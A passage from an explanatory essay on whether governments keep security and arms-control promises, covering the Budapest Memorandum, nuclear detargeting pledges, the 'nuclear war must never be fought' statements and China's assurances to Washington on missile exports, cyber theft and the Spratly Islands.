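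The two subjects are still connected. In *Damage Control*, Budjeryn and Umland (2021) stress that the signatories explicitly tied Ukraine's security to the Nonproliferation Treaty, so the breach weakened a central reason for other countries to go without nuclear weapons. The objection also partly restates the lesson that a promise is least reliable when breaking it offers the most gain. In *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, Alexei Hoffman concludes that governments should stop using security assurances to persuade countries to disarm. That may go too far, since Belarus and Kazakhstan accepted the same bargain on the same day and Russia has invaded neither. Their safety is weak evidence that the promises protected them, though, because Russia has had friendlier relations with both.

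### Guarantees in the current talks

Ukrainian leaders now cite the Budapest Memorandum when they are offered new promises. Interfax-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy* (2024) reported that Zelensky said on the thirtieth anniversary that the memorandum had "not worked for a single day" and called for real alliances and weapons. Bill Clinton, who signed it for the United States, said in 2023 that he regretted his part in persuading Ukraine to disarm. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026), he wrote on 5 December 2026 that Ukrainians had kept their word and could expect the other signatories to do the same.

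The dispute over wording has also returned. Jared Kushner, one of Donald Trump's envoys, has spoken of "Article 5-style security guarantees", referring to NATO's collective-defence clause, though even that lets each ally decide what help to give. Kuchma told Averre that a new agreement must specify "exactly who does what, and under precisely what circumstances". Russia insists that Ukraine stay out of NATO and accept no foreign troops, and Pifer thinks guarantees within those limits would be meaningless.

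Ukraine could also leave the Nonproliferation Treaty, which lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. When Ukraine's parliament approved the treaty in 1994, it declared that Ukraine would have this right if a nuclear power threatened or used force against it. Soldatenko warns that a ceasefire might weaken this right, so Ukraine could again give up a claim to nuclear weapons before it knows whether the promises it gets in return will be kept.

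## Joint statements on targeting and on never fighting a nuclear war

On 14 January 1994, the day Ukraine agreed in Moscow to send its strategic warheads to Russia, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to order the "detargeting" of their own strategic nuclear missiles by 30 May (*Moscow Declaration*, 1994, in the Public Papers of the Presidents). Detargeting means removing an adversary's coordinates from the settings of missiles on alert. The presidents declared that their countries would no longer run their nuclear forces from day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". Russia later broke its promise about Ukraine's borders in public view, but outsiders cannot check whether either country kept the detargeting promise, because they cannot see what coordinates a missile holds.

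### What changed inside the missiles

A ballistic missile steers itself with a guidance computer. Before launch, the computer needs the missile's position, the direction it is facing and the coordinates where the warheads should land. In flight, the computer tracks the missile's motion and corrects its course until the missile releases the warheads. Nobody can call the missile back or order it to destroy itself, so the coordinates in the computer at launch determine what it hits.

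American crews left the computers of submarine-based Trident missiles and silo-based Peacekeepers without targets. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference to keep its guidance system aligned, the Federation of American Scientists explains, so crews gave it coordinates in the open ocean. On 31 May 1994 the Pentagon reported that the work was complete and that its 500 Minuteman IIIs now had ocean targets, according to a summary in the Federation's *Mutual Detargeting News*. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, reported in 1997 that Russian officials called their version "zero flight missions".

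Neither government gave up its war plans. A crew could restore a target by loading its coordinates back into the missile's computer. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) wrote in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that this would take seconds, while the Federation of American Scientists put it at seconds to minutes. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Primed and ready*, Blair (2007) wrote that the two countries still aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at each other, "contrary to popular belief". He meant that their plans still assigned the weapons to targets in the other country, even when the coordinates were not loaded in the missiles' computers.

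The promise may have changed even less on the Russian side. Blair and his co-authors maintained that a Russian missile launched without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, perhaps a silo in Montana or a command centre in London or Beijing. The Russian journalist Pavel Felgenhauer, writing in The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, thought that Russian missiles received their targets along with the launch signal, because Soviet planners had to prepare for war with any combination of four nuclear powers. Crews therefore had very little to remove. The two accounts differ on what a Russian missile stores in its memory, but both suggest that the promise made little difference.

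### What officials claimed and what critics replied

Supporters of the 1994 deal valued it partly as a sign that relations had improved. They also argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). The deal did reduce the danger from American missiles, since one launched by a technical fault would fall into the ocean or at least have no city programmed as its target. If Blair was right about the automatic switch, the deal did not reduce the danger from Russian missiles, which worried Americans more.

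Detargeting also did not protect against a launch that leaders ordered by mistake. On 25 January 1995, eight months after the deadline, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. The alarm reached Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase, the first time anyone had done so in an emergency. After about eight minutes, officers established that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was an American scientific probe. Norway had told Moscow about it weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. If Yeltsin had ordered a launch, detargeting would hardly have slowed his forces in sending the missiles to their wartime targets.

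Felgenhauer quoted the Russian military's official assurance that the country's security had "not suffered in the least". American critics also thought Russia had given up little, but they saw this as a weakness of the agreement. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* reported that some observers called the agreement purely symbolic and totally unverifiable, but the article itself argued that it had far-reaching implications for nuclear planning.

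Clinton made a similar agreement with Chinese president Jiang Zemin in Beijing on 27 June 1998. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) records it in one sentence, which says the two countries will not target the strategic nuclear weapons they control at each other. Ten days later the Pentagon said that nobody had yet worked out any details, and that American forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The United States therefore had nothing to change. China's practice of storing most warheads away from its missiles was a much better safeguard against an accidental strike than changing target coordinates.

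The two presidents nevertheless made large claims for the agreement. Jiang said it showed that their countries were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. Clinton said it "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental nuclear launch, as Diamond reported in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. He was wrong, because detargeting changes where a missile lands but doesn't prevent an accidental launch. Earlier that month, his spokesman had more carefully said only that such a deal lent "some measure of stability" to deterrence, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1998).

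Clinton had also told American audiences for years that no nuclear missiles were aimed at them. J. Michael Waller challenged this claim before a House subcommittee in *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (1997). After the Beijing summit, he argued that Clinton's request to China proved the claim false. Waller had a point about the occasions when Clinton had not limited the claim to Russian missiles. Even about Russia, Clinton was stating as fact something his government had no way to confirm.

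### A promise about the state of software

To check the promise, an inspector would have had to examine the guidance computer and the launch centre's equipment, which would have exposed some of either country's most closely guarded secrets. The result would have been out of date as soon as the inspector left, because the crew could reload the coordinates within moments. Neither government let outside observers confirm the change in 1994. In June 1997 the House of Representatives considered a measure on presidential certification of Russian detargeting, which the Federation's *Mutual Detargeting* (1998) lists among its documents. The president would have had to rely largely on Russia's word to certify it.

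Physical steps are easier to check and slower to undo. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert, and the air force moved their weapons into storage. He also stood down 450 Minuteman II missiles. Crews disabled them by pinning open the switches that ignite the engines, so someone would have had to enter each silo to reactivate its missile. Blair and his co-authors wanted both countries to do the same with most of their other missiles, and pointed out that existing treaty inspections could confirm many of these steps.

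At a ceremony in Paris on 27 May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries, but his aides quickly explained that he meant detargeting. Unlike detargeting, removing warheads would have taken weeks to reverse, and satellites could have observed the work. Russia had already made the detargeting promise to the United States, Britain and France, so the corrected pledge added only NATO's non-nuclear members.

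In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair later proposed a version of detargeting that would be "operationally meaningful, rather than cosmetic", because crews would need many hours to restore the targets. He gave the idea only qualified support, conceding that outsiders could still see and verify little of it.

Nobody has shown that any of the three governments broke its promise. The United States gave the fullest account of what it had done, but outsiders could not confirm even that. Strictly, nobody can determine whether Russia and China kept their promises, or whether all three governments have kept theirs ever since. But even if every computer has held the right settings since 1994, each country could still have hit the same targets almost as soon as its leader gave the order.

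### One sentence in 1985, 2022 and 2026

The best-known joint declaration about nuclear weapons requires less than detargeting, which at least made someone do something. Ronald Reagan had said in speeches that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" before he and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the sentence in Geneva in November 1985. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated it in June 2021. The leaders of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty repeated it on 3 January 2022, as did Xi Jinping, Putin and Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

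| Statement | Leaders | What else they agreed on nuclear weapons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev | Not to seek military superiority, and to speed up talks based on the principle of halving their nuclear arms | Treaties in 1987 and 1991 that cut their arsenals |
| Five powers, 2022 | Biden, Putin, Xi, Emmanuel Macron and Boris Johnson | That none of their nuclear weapons are targeted at each other or at any other state | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine 52 days later |
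| Shenzhen, 2026 | Xi, Putin and Trump | To hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons | No date for the dialogue by late November |

The sentence makes a judgement about war and then states a moral rule, but the rule does not mention any government, weapon or action. A government can build more warheads, put them on higher alert, threaten its neighbours with them and plan to use them first, and still maintain that nuclear war must never be fought. Most governments that do these things would say they are trying to prevent a nuclear war.

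Only a nuclear war would clearly contradict the statement that such a war must never be fought, and even then each side could blame the other for starting it. A government that exploded one small weapon on a battlefield might deny that this was a nuclear war. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, so every nuclear power has technically kept to the statement since then, including those that never endorsed it.

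Large cuts followed the Geneva statement, but Reagan and Gorbachev had also named something to negotiate about and sent officials to do it. The statement itself probably helped each leader persuade a suspicious public that the other was serious. Settling how many missiles each side would scrap took years of bargaining.

The five leaders' 2022 claim about targeting was broader than the promises of the 1990s because it covered all their nuclear weapons and all countries, but it was no easier to check. They also declared that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". Russia's conduct soon became harder to reconcile with that declaration than with the more famous one that a nuclear war must never be fought.

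### Russia's threats, Belarus and the 2024 doctrine

When Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he warned that any outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a "special regime of combat duty", although American officials said they saw no significant change in those forces. On 21 September, with his army retreating in north-eastern Ukraine, he said that Russia would use all the means it had to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. Nine days later he declared four more Ukrainian regions to be Russian territory.

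These threats do not contradict the statement that a nuclear war must never be fought, because every policy of nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to fight one. They are harder to reconcile with the line about defensive purposes, because Russia was using its nuclear weapons to keep other countries from helping the victim of an invasion. Russia would answer that it was acting in self-defence and deterring NATO from joining the war, and the text did not define defence, so it could not be used to refute this.

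Putin contradicted a more specific declaration the following spring. On 21 March 2023 he and Xi stated in Moscow that all nuclear powers should refrain from deploying nuclear weapons abroad and withdraw any already there. They plainly meant the United States, which has kept nuclear bombs in allied European countries since the 1950s. On 25 March Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said that a storage site would be ready by 1 July, and that Russia had already supplied Iskander missiles and helped to adapt ten Belarusian aircraft. Much of this work must have happened before he signed the statement with Xi.

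Putin defended the decision by saying that the United States had done the same for decades. That is a fair reply to an American complaint, since Washington had never promised to withdraw its bombs from abroad, but it does not explain why he had just endorsed the opposite principle. His defenders can say that the text set out a principle for nuclear powers and was not a promise by Russia, but a reader in Beijing could reasonably have expected Russia to follow it for at least a week. China's foreign ministry did not criticise him publicly, and its spokeswoman responded by recalling the five-power statement of January 2022.

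Russia also revised its nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The previous version, from 2020, allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The new one lowers the bar to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, a clear reference to Ukraine and its Western suppliers. Exactly two years later, Putin reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought, which required no change to the doctrine.

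The United States and China pass this easy test in the same way, because no reading of the sentence forbids Trump's order on nuclear testing, the American refusal to rule out first use or China's growing stockpile.

### Whether the words give others something to cite

Defenders of such statements say they are valuable because other governments can quote them when trying to restrain a nuclear power. Since that power's own leader approved the words, the warning sounds like a reminder. Their best evidence is from the autumn of 2022, when American officials feared that Russia might use a tactical nuclear weapon if its front in southern Ukraine collapsed.

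On 26 October India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart by telephone that neither side should resort to the nuclear option. On 4 November Xi told the visiting German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that countries should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons and that nuclear wars must not be fought. Ten days later Xi and Biden agreed on the same points and applied them to Ukraine, according to the White House, though the Chinese account of the meeting left this out. Russia then accepted a declaration by the G20, a group of large economies, that the use or threat of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible".

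That December, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said the concerns raised by Xi and by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were having an effect on the Russians. He had access to intelligence that outsiders lack, but he had a reason to praise two governments whose help Washington wanted. Nobody has published evidence of what Putin would have done without the warnings.

It is even less clear that the warnings depended on the January statement. India had not signed it, and Singh appealed to humanity in general. China could have cited its own no-first-use pledge instead. Moscow had a stronger reason than the statement to listen to both countries, because it relied on them to buy its oil. The United States had also threatened it with catastrophic consequences, and using one or two battlefield weapons might have gained it little.

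The timing raises another doubt. Putin said on 27 October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense, and on 2 November the Russian foreign ministry reaffirmed the January statement. Both came before Xi spoke in public, although he may have said something in private earlier. The reaffirmation does show that the January statement was useful to Moscow too, because it let Russia calm foreign governments without withdrawing any particular threat.

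A modest version of the defence therefore holds. China was unwilling to side with the West against Russia, and a sentence Putin had agreed to made it easier for Xi to object to nuclear threats without appearing to take the West's side. That probably helped a little. But if the sentence worked, it was because governments that Russia needed chose to repeat it at the right moment. Beijing repeated it in March 2023, but Russia still went ahead with the deployment in Belarus.

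### The Shenzhen declaration and its dialogue

The American, Russian and Chinese presidents first met as a group of three for about 90 minutes, alongside a regional economic summit. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four numbered points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. The others deal with reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The leaders did not repeat the 2022 claim about targeting. Trump said he and Xi had also agreed on the value of guardrails for artificial intelligence, but the three-way declaration does not mention them.

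Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, welcomed the line on nuclear war but told Reuters that the world needed "much more than rhetoric".

The planned dialogue is the only part of the nuclear text that the three governments could fail to carry out. Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that it has no date, venue or agenda, and contrasted it with the 1987 summit, when Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to set up centres for reducing nuclear risk in both capitals. Without a deadline, it will be hard to say when the governments have broken their promise rather than delayed it.

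Early statements from Moscow were mixed. The day after the summit, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for expecting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, with Washington alone or among the three, Kommersant reported. But he added that the leaders' meeting might bring detailed discussion closer. On 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would follow up the Shenzhen talks and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. The two men may have been referring to different kinds of talks, because governments can discuss how to avoid accidents and misunderstandings without negotiating limits on weapons.

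China's position may also have softened slightly. It has long insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks, but Arms Control Today noted that Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat this condition. However, Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, so they may have made the demand in private.

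Earlier talks of this kind ended because of disputes over other issues. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Shenzhen declaration mentions neither Ukraine nor Taiwan, and a dispute over either could also stop the new dialogue.

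## China's promises to Washington on missile exports, cyber theft and the Spratly Islands

Since the late 1980s, Washington has pressed Beijing to stop selling missiles, hacking companies to steal their secrets and arming disputed islands. Beijing eventually gave some form of assurance on each. China had made its no-first-use pledge and its halt to nuclear tests to the whole world on its own terms, but it gave these later assurances to Washington at its request, usually with sanctions or a summit in prospect. Disputes over Taiwan were disrupting such promises long before American arms sales to the island ended the arms control talks of 2023.

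### Missile sales and the first assurances

In 1988 American officials were shocked to find that China was selling Saudi Arabia the DF-3, a medium-range missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead. China said it had modified the missiles so that they could not carry one. The deal reportedly earned $3 billion, while Deng Xiaoping's government was cutting military orders and telling arms factories to support themselves. Chinese firms were also developing two smaller missiles for export, the M-9 (with a range of 600 kilometres) and the M-11 (about 290 kilometres). By mid-1988 Syria had made a down payment on M-9s, and Pakistan was negotiating for M-11s.

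That September, Deng told the US defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, that China would show restraint, but did not say which missiles or countries he meant. Carlucci said he was "fully satisfied". In December 1989 the Chinese foreign ministry said that, apart from the Saudi sale, China had "no plans to sell" medium-range missiles to the Middle East. Beijing then refused to define "medium-range". Washington rewarded both statements by allowing Chinese rockets to launch American-made satellites.

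The United States wanted China to accept the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which Washington and six allies had set up in 1987. It restricts exports of missiles that can carry a payload of 500 kilograms or more at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts and equipment for making them. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, describes it as a set of voluntary guidelines with no legal authority. China had no part in drafting the guidelines, and its officials objected that they restricted missiles, which China made well, but not strike aircraft, which the United States sold in large numbers.

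In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. In November his secretary of state, James Baker, went to Beijing and announced that China intended to observe the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and that this covered its M-9 and M-11 missiles. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "may consider observing" the guidelines. China confirmed its promise in a secret letter in February 1992, and the United States lifted the sanctions.

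Baker later wrote that the Chinese had insisted on "intends to observe" instead of "will observe", which he took as a hint that someone in China's arms industry might cheat. He also conceded that the promise had probably not covered the M-11 missile, although he had told Congress that it did.

### The M-11s in Pakistan

China cancelled the Syrian contract despite the down payment. But Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre, told the US Senate in 1998 that China had delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, a close partner, in November 1992, less than eight months after the sanctions ended. China denied delivering any.

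China also had a technical argument that the M-11 was outside the limits, because its makers advertised a range of 290 kilometres with an 800-kilogram load, just short of the 300-kilometre threshold. The United States went by what the missile could do. A rocket flies farther with a lighter load, so an M-11 carrying only 500 kilograms would pass 300 kilometres.

In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions, but only for M-11 components, because the State Department did not think it could prove that complete missiles had arrived. The CIA thought they had. Concluding that they had would have required harsher penalties, so the administration had a reason to leave the question open. According to Kan, the administration did not conclude until 2000 that Chinese organisations had transferred complete M-11s, and it then waived the penalties.

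China responded to the 1993 sanctions by threatening to reconsider its promise, but the two governments reached a new bargain on 4 October 1994. The text, in the US Department of State's *The US and China* (1994), provides that once the United States lifts the sanctions, China "will not export ground-to-ground ..." that are "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The words "inherently capable" meant that China could no longer argue that a missile was exempt because its advertised range was under 300 kilometres. The promise was also stricter than the MTCR, which sets a presumption against such exports but does not ban them outright.

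The two sides described the deal differently on the day. Secretary of State Warren Christopher called it a "global and verifiable" ban, and Scherr (1994) reported in *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* that he said it also covered components. The Chinese promise mentions neither components nor verification. China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, told the same audience that China was reaffirming its March 1992 promise. Wolfsthal (1994) wrote in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that "history repeated itself", because the United States was again lifting sanctions in return for a promise to follow the guidelines. In its editorial *China and Arms*, the Los Angeles Times warned that China could exploit an ambiguity in the deal.

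### From complete missiles to parts and factories

China exported no complete missiles of this class after 1994, but its companies sold the means of making them. They helped Pakistan build a factory for its own version of the M-11 and supplied Iran with machine tools, special steel and guidance equipment. In 1995 Chinese officials told Washington for the first time that they accepted the MTCR's guidelines but not its annex, which lists the controlled parts and materials. Kan notes, however, that a 1996 State Department fact sheet said China had accepted the annex, while a 2000 Senate report said the department had told Congress that China had not.

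In June 1998 China promised to prevent exports of "equipment, materials or technology" that could help India or Pakistan build nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. Gary Samore, who worked on proliferation in the Clinton White House, said that Chinese firms began to increase their help to Pakistan later that year. China froze talks on missile exports after American aircraft mistakenly bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999.

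China made its next promise on 21 November 2000, as it prepared to deal with a new American president. The foreign ministry's statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), says that China has "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles "that can be used to deliver nuclear weapons", defined as those able to carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China also promised to publish a list of controlled exports "at an early date". *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that, in return, Washington dropped sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing licences for satellite launches.

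Within months of China's promise in 2000, a Chinese company sent 12 shipments of missile components to Pakistan, according to a press report that Kan cites. The United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation on 1 September 2001. China called the charge groundless, but it also argued that its promise did not apply to contracts signed earlier.

| Disputed point | China's position | American position | What later texts said |
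|---|---|---|---|
| The M-11 | Its advertised range is below the limit | With a lighter load it exceeds the limit | The 1994 text covers "inherently capable" missiles |
| Parts and machinery | China never accepted the annex | The guidelines include them | The 2000 promise forbids help "in any way" |
| Help to Pakistan in 1998 and 1999 | It went to missiles that could not carry nuclear weapons | It broke the June 1998 promise | The 2000 promise defines such missiles by range and payload |
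| Contracts signed before November 2000 | The promise does not apply to them | It does | The two sides had not agreed by the end of 2001 |

Both governments could claim to be right because Chinese negotiators offered narrow or private wording and American officials announced a broader version. Baker's admission supports China's reading of the 1991 promise. China's later argument about nuclear capability is much weaker, because China had already accepted in 1994 that missiles should be judged by their actual capability. If American intelligence about the help to Pakistan is correct, China secretly broke its 1998 promise.

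China published its missile export rules on 25 August 2002, two months before a summit with President George W. Bush. Gordon (2002), in *China Issues Missile Export Controls*, noted that China had promised the rules almost two years earlier. The list of controlled items followed that of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). A white paper of December 2003, *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures*, presents the new rules as part of "a fairly complete legal framework". China applied to join the regime in 2004, but its members have not admitted it.

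By then, selling complete missiles had also become less attractive. Cheap Russian weapons had flooded the market, and Iraq's defeat in 1991 had hurt the reputation of Chinese arms. Each satellite launch earned a Chinese company between $15 million and $30 million and caused much less diplomatic trouble. American pressure therefore worked best on a trade whose profits were already shrinking.

The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) reports that, according to official American sources, the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in missile transfers. Private and state-linked suppliers have continued the trade. The State Department said in April 2026 that "entities in China" were Iran's main source for a range of ballistic missile equipment. American officials raised a number of cases with Beijing in 2022, and most were still unresolved when the department reported on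 them the following year. Vann Van Diepen, a former American official, argued in 2017 that Beijing had never put enough effort into stopping such trade, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". Beijing has apparently kept its promise on complete missiles but has not made Chinese companies comply with its promise on parts.

### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

American companies had complained for years that hackers working for the Chinese state stole their designs and business plans to help Chinese competitors. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts, and in April 2015 President Barack Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers. On 16 September, just before Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State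 Visit*.

The two presidents announced an agreement at the White House on 25 September. Under the official American text, quoted by Conventus Law (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge applied to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rennack and Theohary, explains that the governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to review the answers at a dialogue twice a year.

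Obama and Xi described the promise slightly differently in the USC US-China Institute's transcript, *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015). Obama limited it to theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, speaking through an interpreter, renounced "online theft of intellectual properties" without mentioning a purpose.

The purpose of the theft mattered to Washington because the United States also spies on foreign governments and companies, but says it does not pass secrets to American firms for profit. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently taken the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the agreement did not forbid them to do so again. To prove a violation, an accuser had to show who had broken into a network, that the state had ordered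 or knowingly supported the theft, and that the state meant to help a business. This intent was especially hard to prove when the stolen secrets had both military and commercial uses.

Obama was openly doubtful about the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015) reported that he repeated his threat of sanctions while standing next to Xi, and that China denied being behind the cyber thefts.

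In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published the best-known count of suspected Chinese hacking before and after the agreement. It examined 262 break-ins since early 2013 and attributed them to 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. These groups were active in far fewer networks than before, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Thirteen of the groups had still broken into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the autumn of 2015. FireEye could count only the intrusions it knew about, so some of the decline may reflect hackers becoming more careful. American intelligence agencies, which had other sources, also reported in 2017 that Chinese activity was well below its level before the agreement.

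By 2018 American officials were saying China had broken its 2015 promise. In March the US Trade Representative made cyber theft part of the case for tariffs on Chinese goods. In December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies in a campaign that ran until that year. Prosecutors said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The deputy attorney general called the campaign a violation of the promise, and Britain and other allies backed the accusation. Beijing said the United States had made up the accusation. No American court could test the evidence because the accused were in China.

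Officials in the Obama administration attributed the earlier decline in thefts to pressure. The decline began just after the indictments of May 2014, and the threat of sanctions may have sustained it. If so, the thefts may have resumed because Beijing had less to lose once Washington was imposing tariffs over many other grievances.

China's apparent compliance may instead have resulted from Xi's changes to the military. He announced a reorganisation in late 2013 and was pursuing corrupt officers at the same time, which made it riskier for army hackers to steal for companies on the side. At the end of 2015 he put many of the military's cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force. Much of the commercial spying then seems to have moved to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were better at hiding it. If so, Xi may have promised to stop something he already wanted to control,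 and some of the apparent compliance was only a change in who did the spying.

The decline began before the agreement, so the agreement did not cause it. Either or both of the other two explanations could be true. The agreement may still have prolonged the decline by giving Washington a specific text to cite against Beijing. If the 2018 charges are right, China's restraint was partial from the start and lasted three years at most.

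### Xi's words about the Spratly Islands

At the same press conference, Xi made a promise about the Spratlys, a group of islands in the South China Sea that China, Vietnam, the Philippines and others claim in whole or in part. China had been dredging sand onto seven reefs there since late 2013. Obama said he had told Xi of his concern about construction and "the militarization of disputed areas". Xi replied that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times. He said the building work did not target any country, "and China does not intend to pursue militarization."

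Xi's spoken words did not specify where China would refrain from militarisation. Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), the official news agency's report that day, identified the place as the Spratlys, which China calls the Nansha Islands. Beijing therefore cannot easily say that Xi was talking about something else. But he did not define militarisation, and "does not intend" describes a plan, which a government can change.

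In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, published satellite images of the new islands that showed anti-aircraft guns and what appeared to be short-range weapons for shooting down cruise missiles. In May 2018 the Pentagon said it had strong evidence that China had deployed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles in the Spratlys, and it withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise. In March 2022 Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, said that China had fully militarised at least three of the islands, with missiles, jamming equipment and fighter jets.

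China's defence ministry responded to the 2016 images by saying that the installations were mainly for self-defence and entirely legitimate. It compared them to getting a slingshot ready when someone is flexing his muscles outside your door. Chinese officials also say that the United States is militarising the sea by sending warships close to the islands. They can fairly add that other claimants also keep garrisons in the Spratlys.

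This reply does not show that China kept the promise. Xi did not make it conditional on the behaviour of other countries, and Obama told the same audience that American ships would continue to sail wherever international law allowed. A weapon can be both defensive and military. Short-range guns that protect an airstrip fit Beijing's reading best, but anti-ship missiles can threaten vessels hundreds of kilometres away. If the promise allowed any weapon that a government calls defensive, it ruled out nothing. On an ordinary reading, China openly broke the promise while maintaining that it had not.

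### Why the results differed

| | Missile exports | Cyber theft | Spratly Islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| American leverage | Sanctions, satellite launches and summits | Criminal charges and threatened sanctions | Protests and naval patrols |
| Wording | Vague in 1991, much tighter by 2000 | Fairly precise, but dependent on motive | One undefined word |
| Value to China | Falling for complete missiles, lasting for parts | High for industry | High for the navy and air force |
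| Visibility of a breach | Intelligence agencies, often late | Security firms and intelligence agencies, with doubts about who gave the orders | Anyone with satellite images |

Of the three promises, China kept the one on the Spratly Islands least well, although it was the easiest for outsiders to check. Satellites showed each stage of the work, but Washington had offered China nothing in return for restraint and had no penalty ready that Beijing feared. Moving weapons to the islands also gave China a lasting military advantage, so keeping this promise meant giving up more than the one sale it lost by cancelling a missile contract.

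Precise wording helped mainly where Washington had the leverage to obtain it. American negotiators closed one loophole after another in the missile promises because each time they had sanctions to lift or satellite launches to offer. These rewards also gave China a reason to make each promise narrow, since it could trade the missing part for another concession later. The three cases are not enough to determine which factor mattered most, because the Spratly promise was the one where Washington had the least leverage, the wording was vaguest and China probably had the strongest military reason to break it.

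### The American promise about Taiwan

Chinese officials often responded to US complaints about missile exports by complaining about US arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communique of 17 August 1982, the United States had said that these sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually.

In September 1992 Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters for $5.8 billion. He was far behind in the polls and announced the sale at the Texas factory where the aircraft were made. The deal was much larger than earlier ones, and the F-16 was a generation ahead of the fighters Taiwan was flying. By Oehler's account, the M-11s reached Pakistan two months later. Nobody has published proof that China sent them in retaliation, but from then on its negotiators linked missile exports to arms sales to Taiwan. Some argued that if Washington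 could read the communique loosely, Beijing could do the same with its missile promises.

Washington defends the sale by arguing that the promise depended on China's seeking a peaceful settlement with Taiwan. President Ronald Reagan recorded this condition in a private memorandum at the time. Supporters of the sale also pointed out that China had just agreed to buy 24 advanced fighters from Russia. The communique refers to China's policy of striving for a peaceful solution, so the condition has some basis in the text. But the text does not provide for larger sales if China buys better aircraft, and Reagan could not amend a public promise through a private memorandum.

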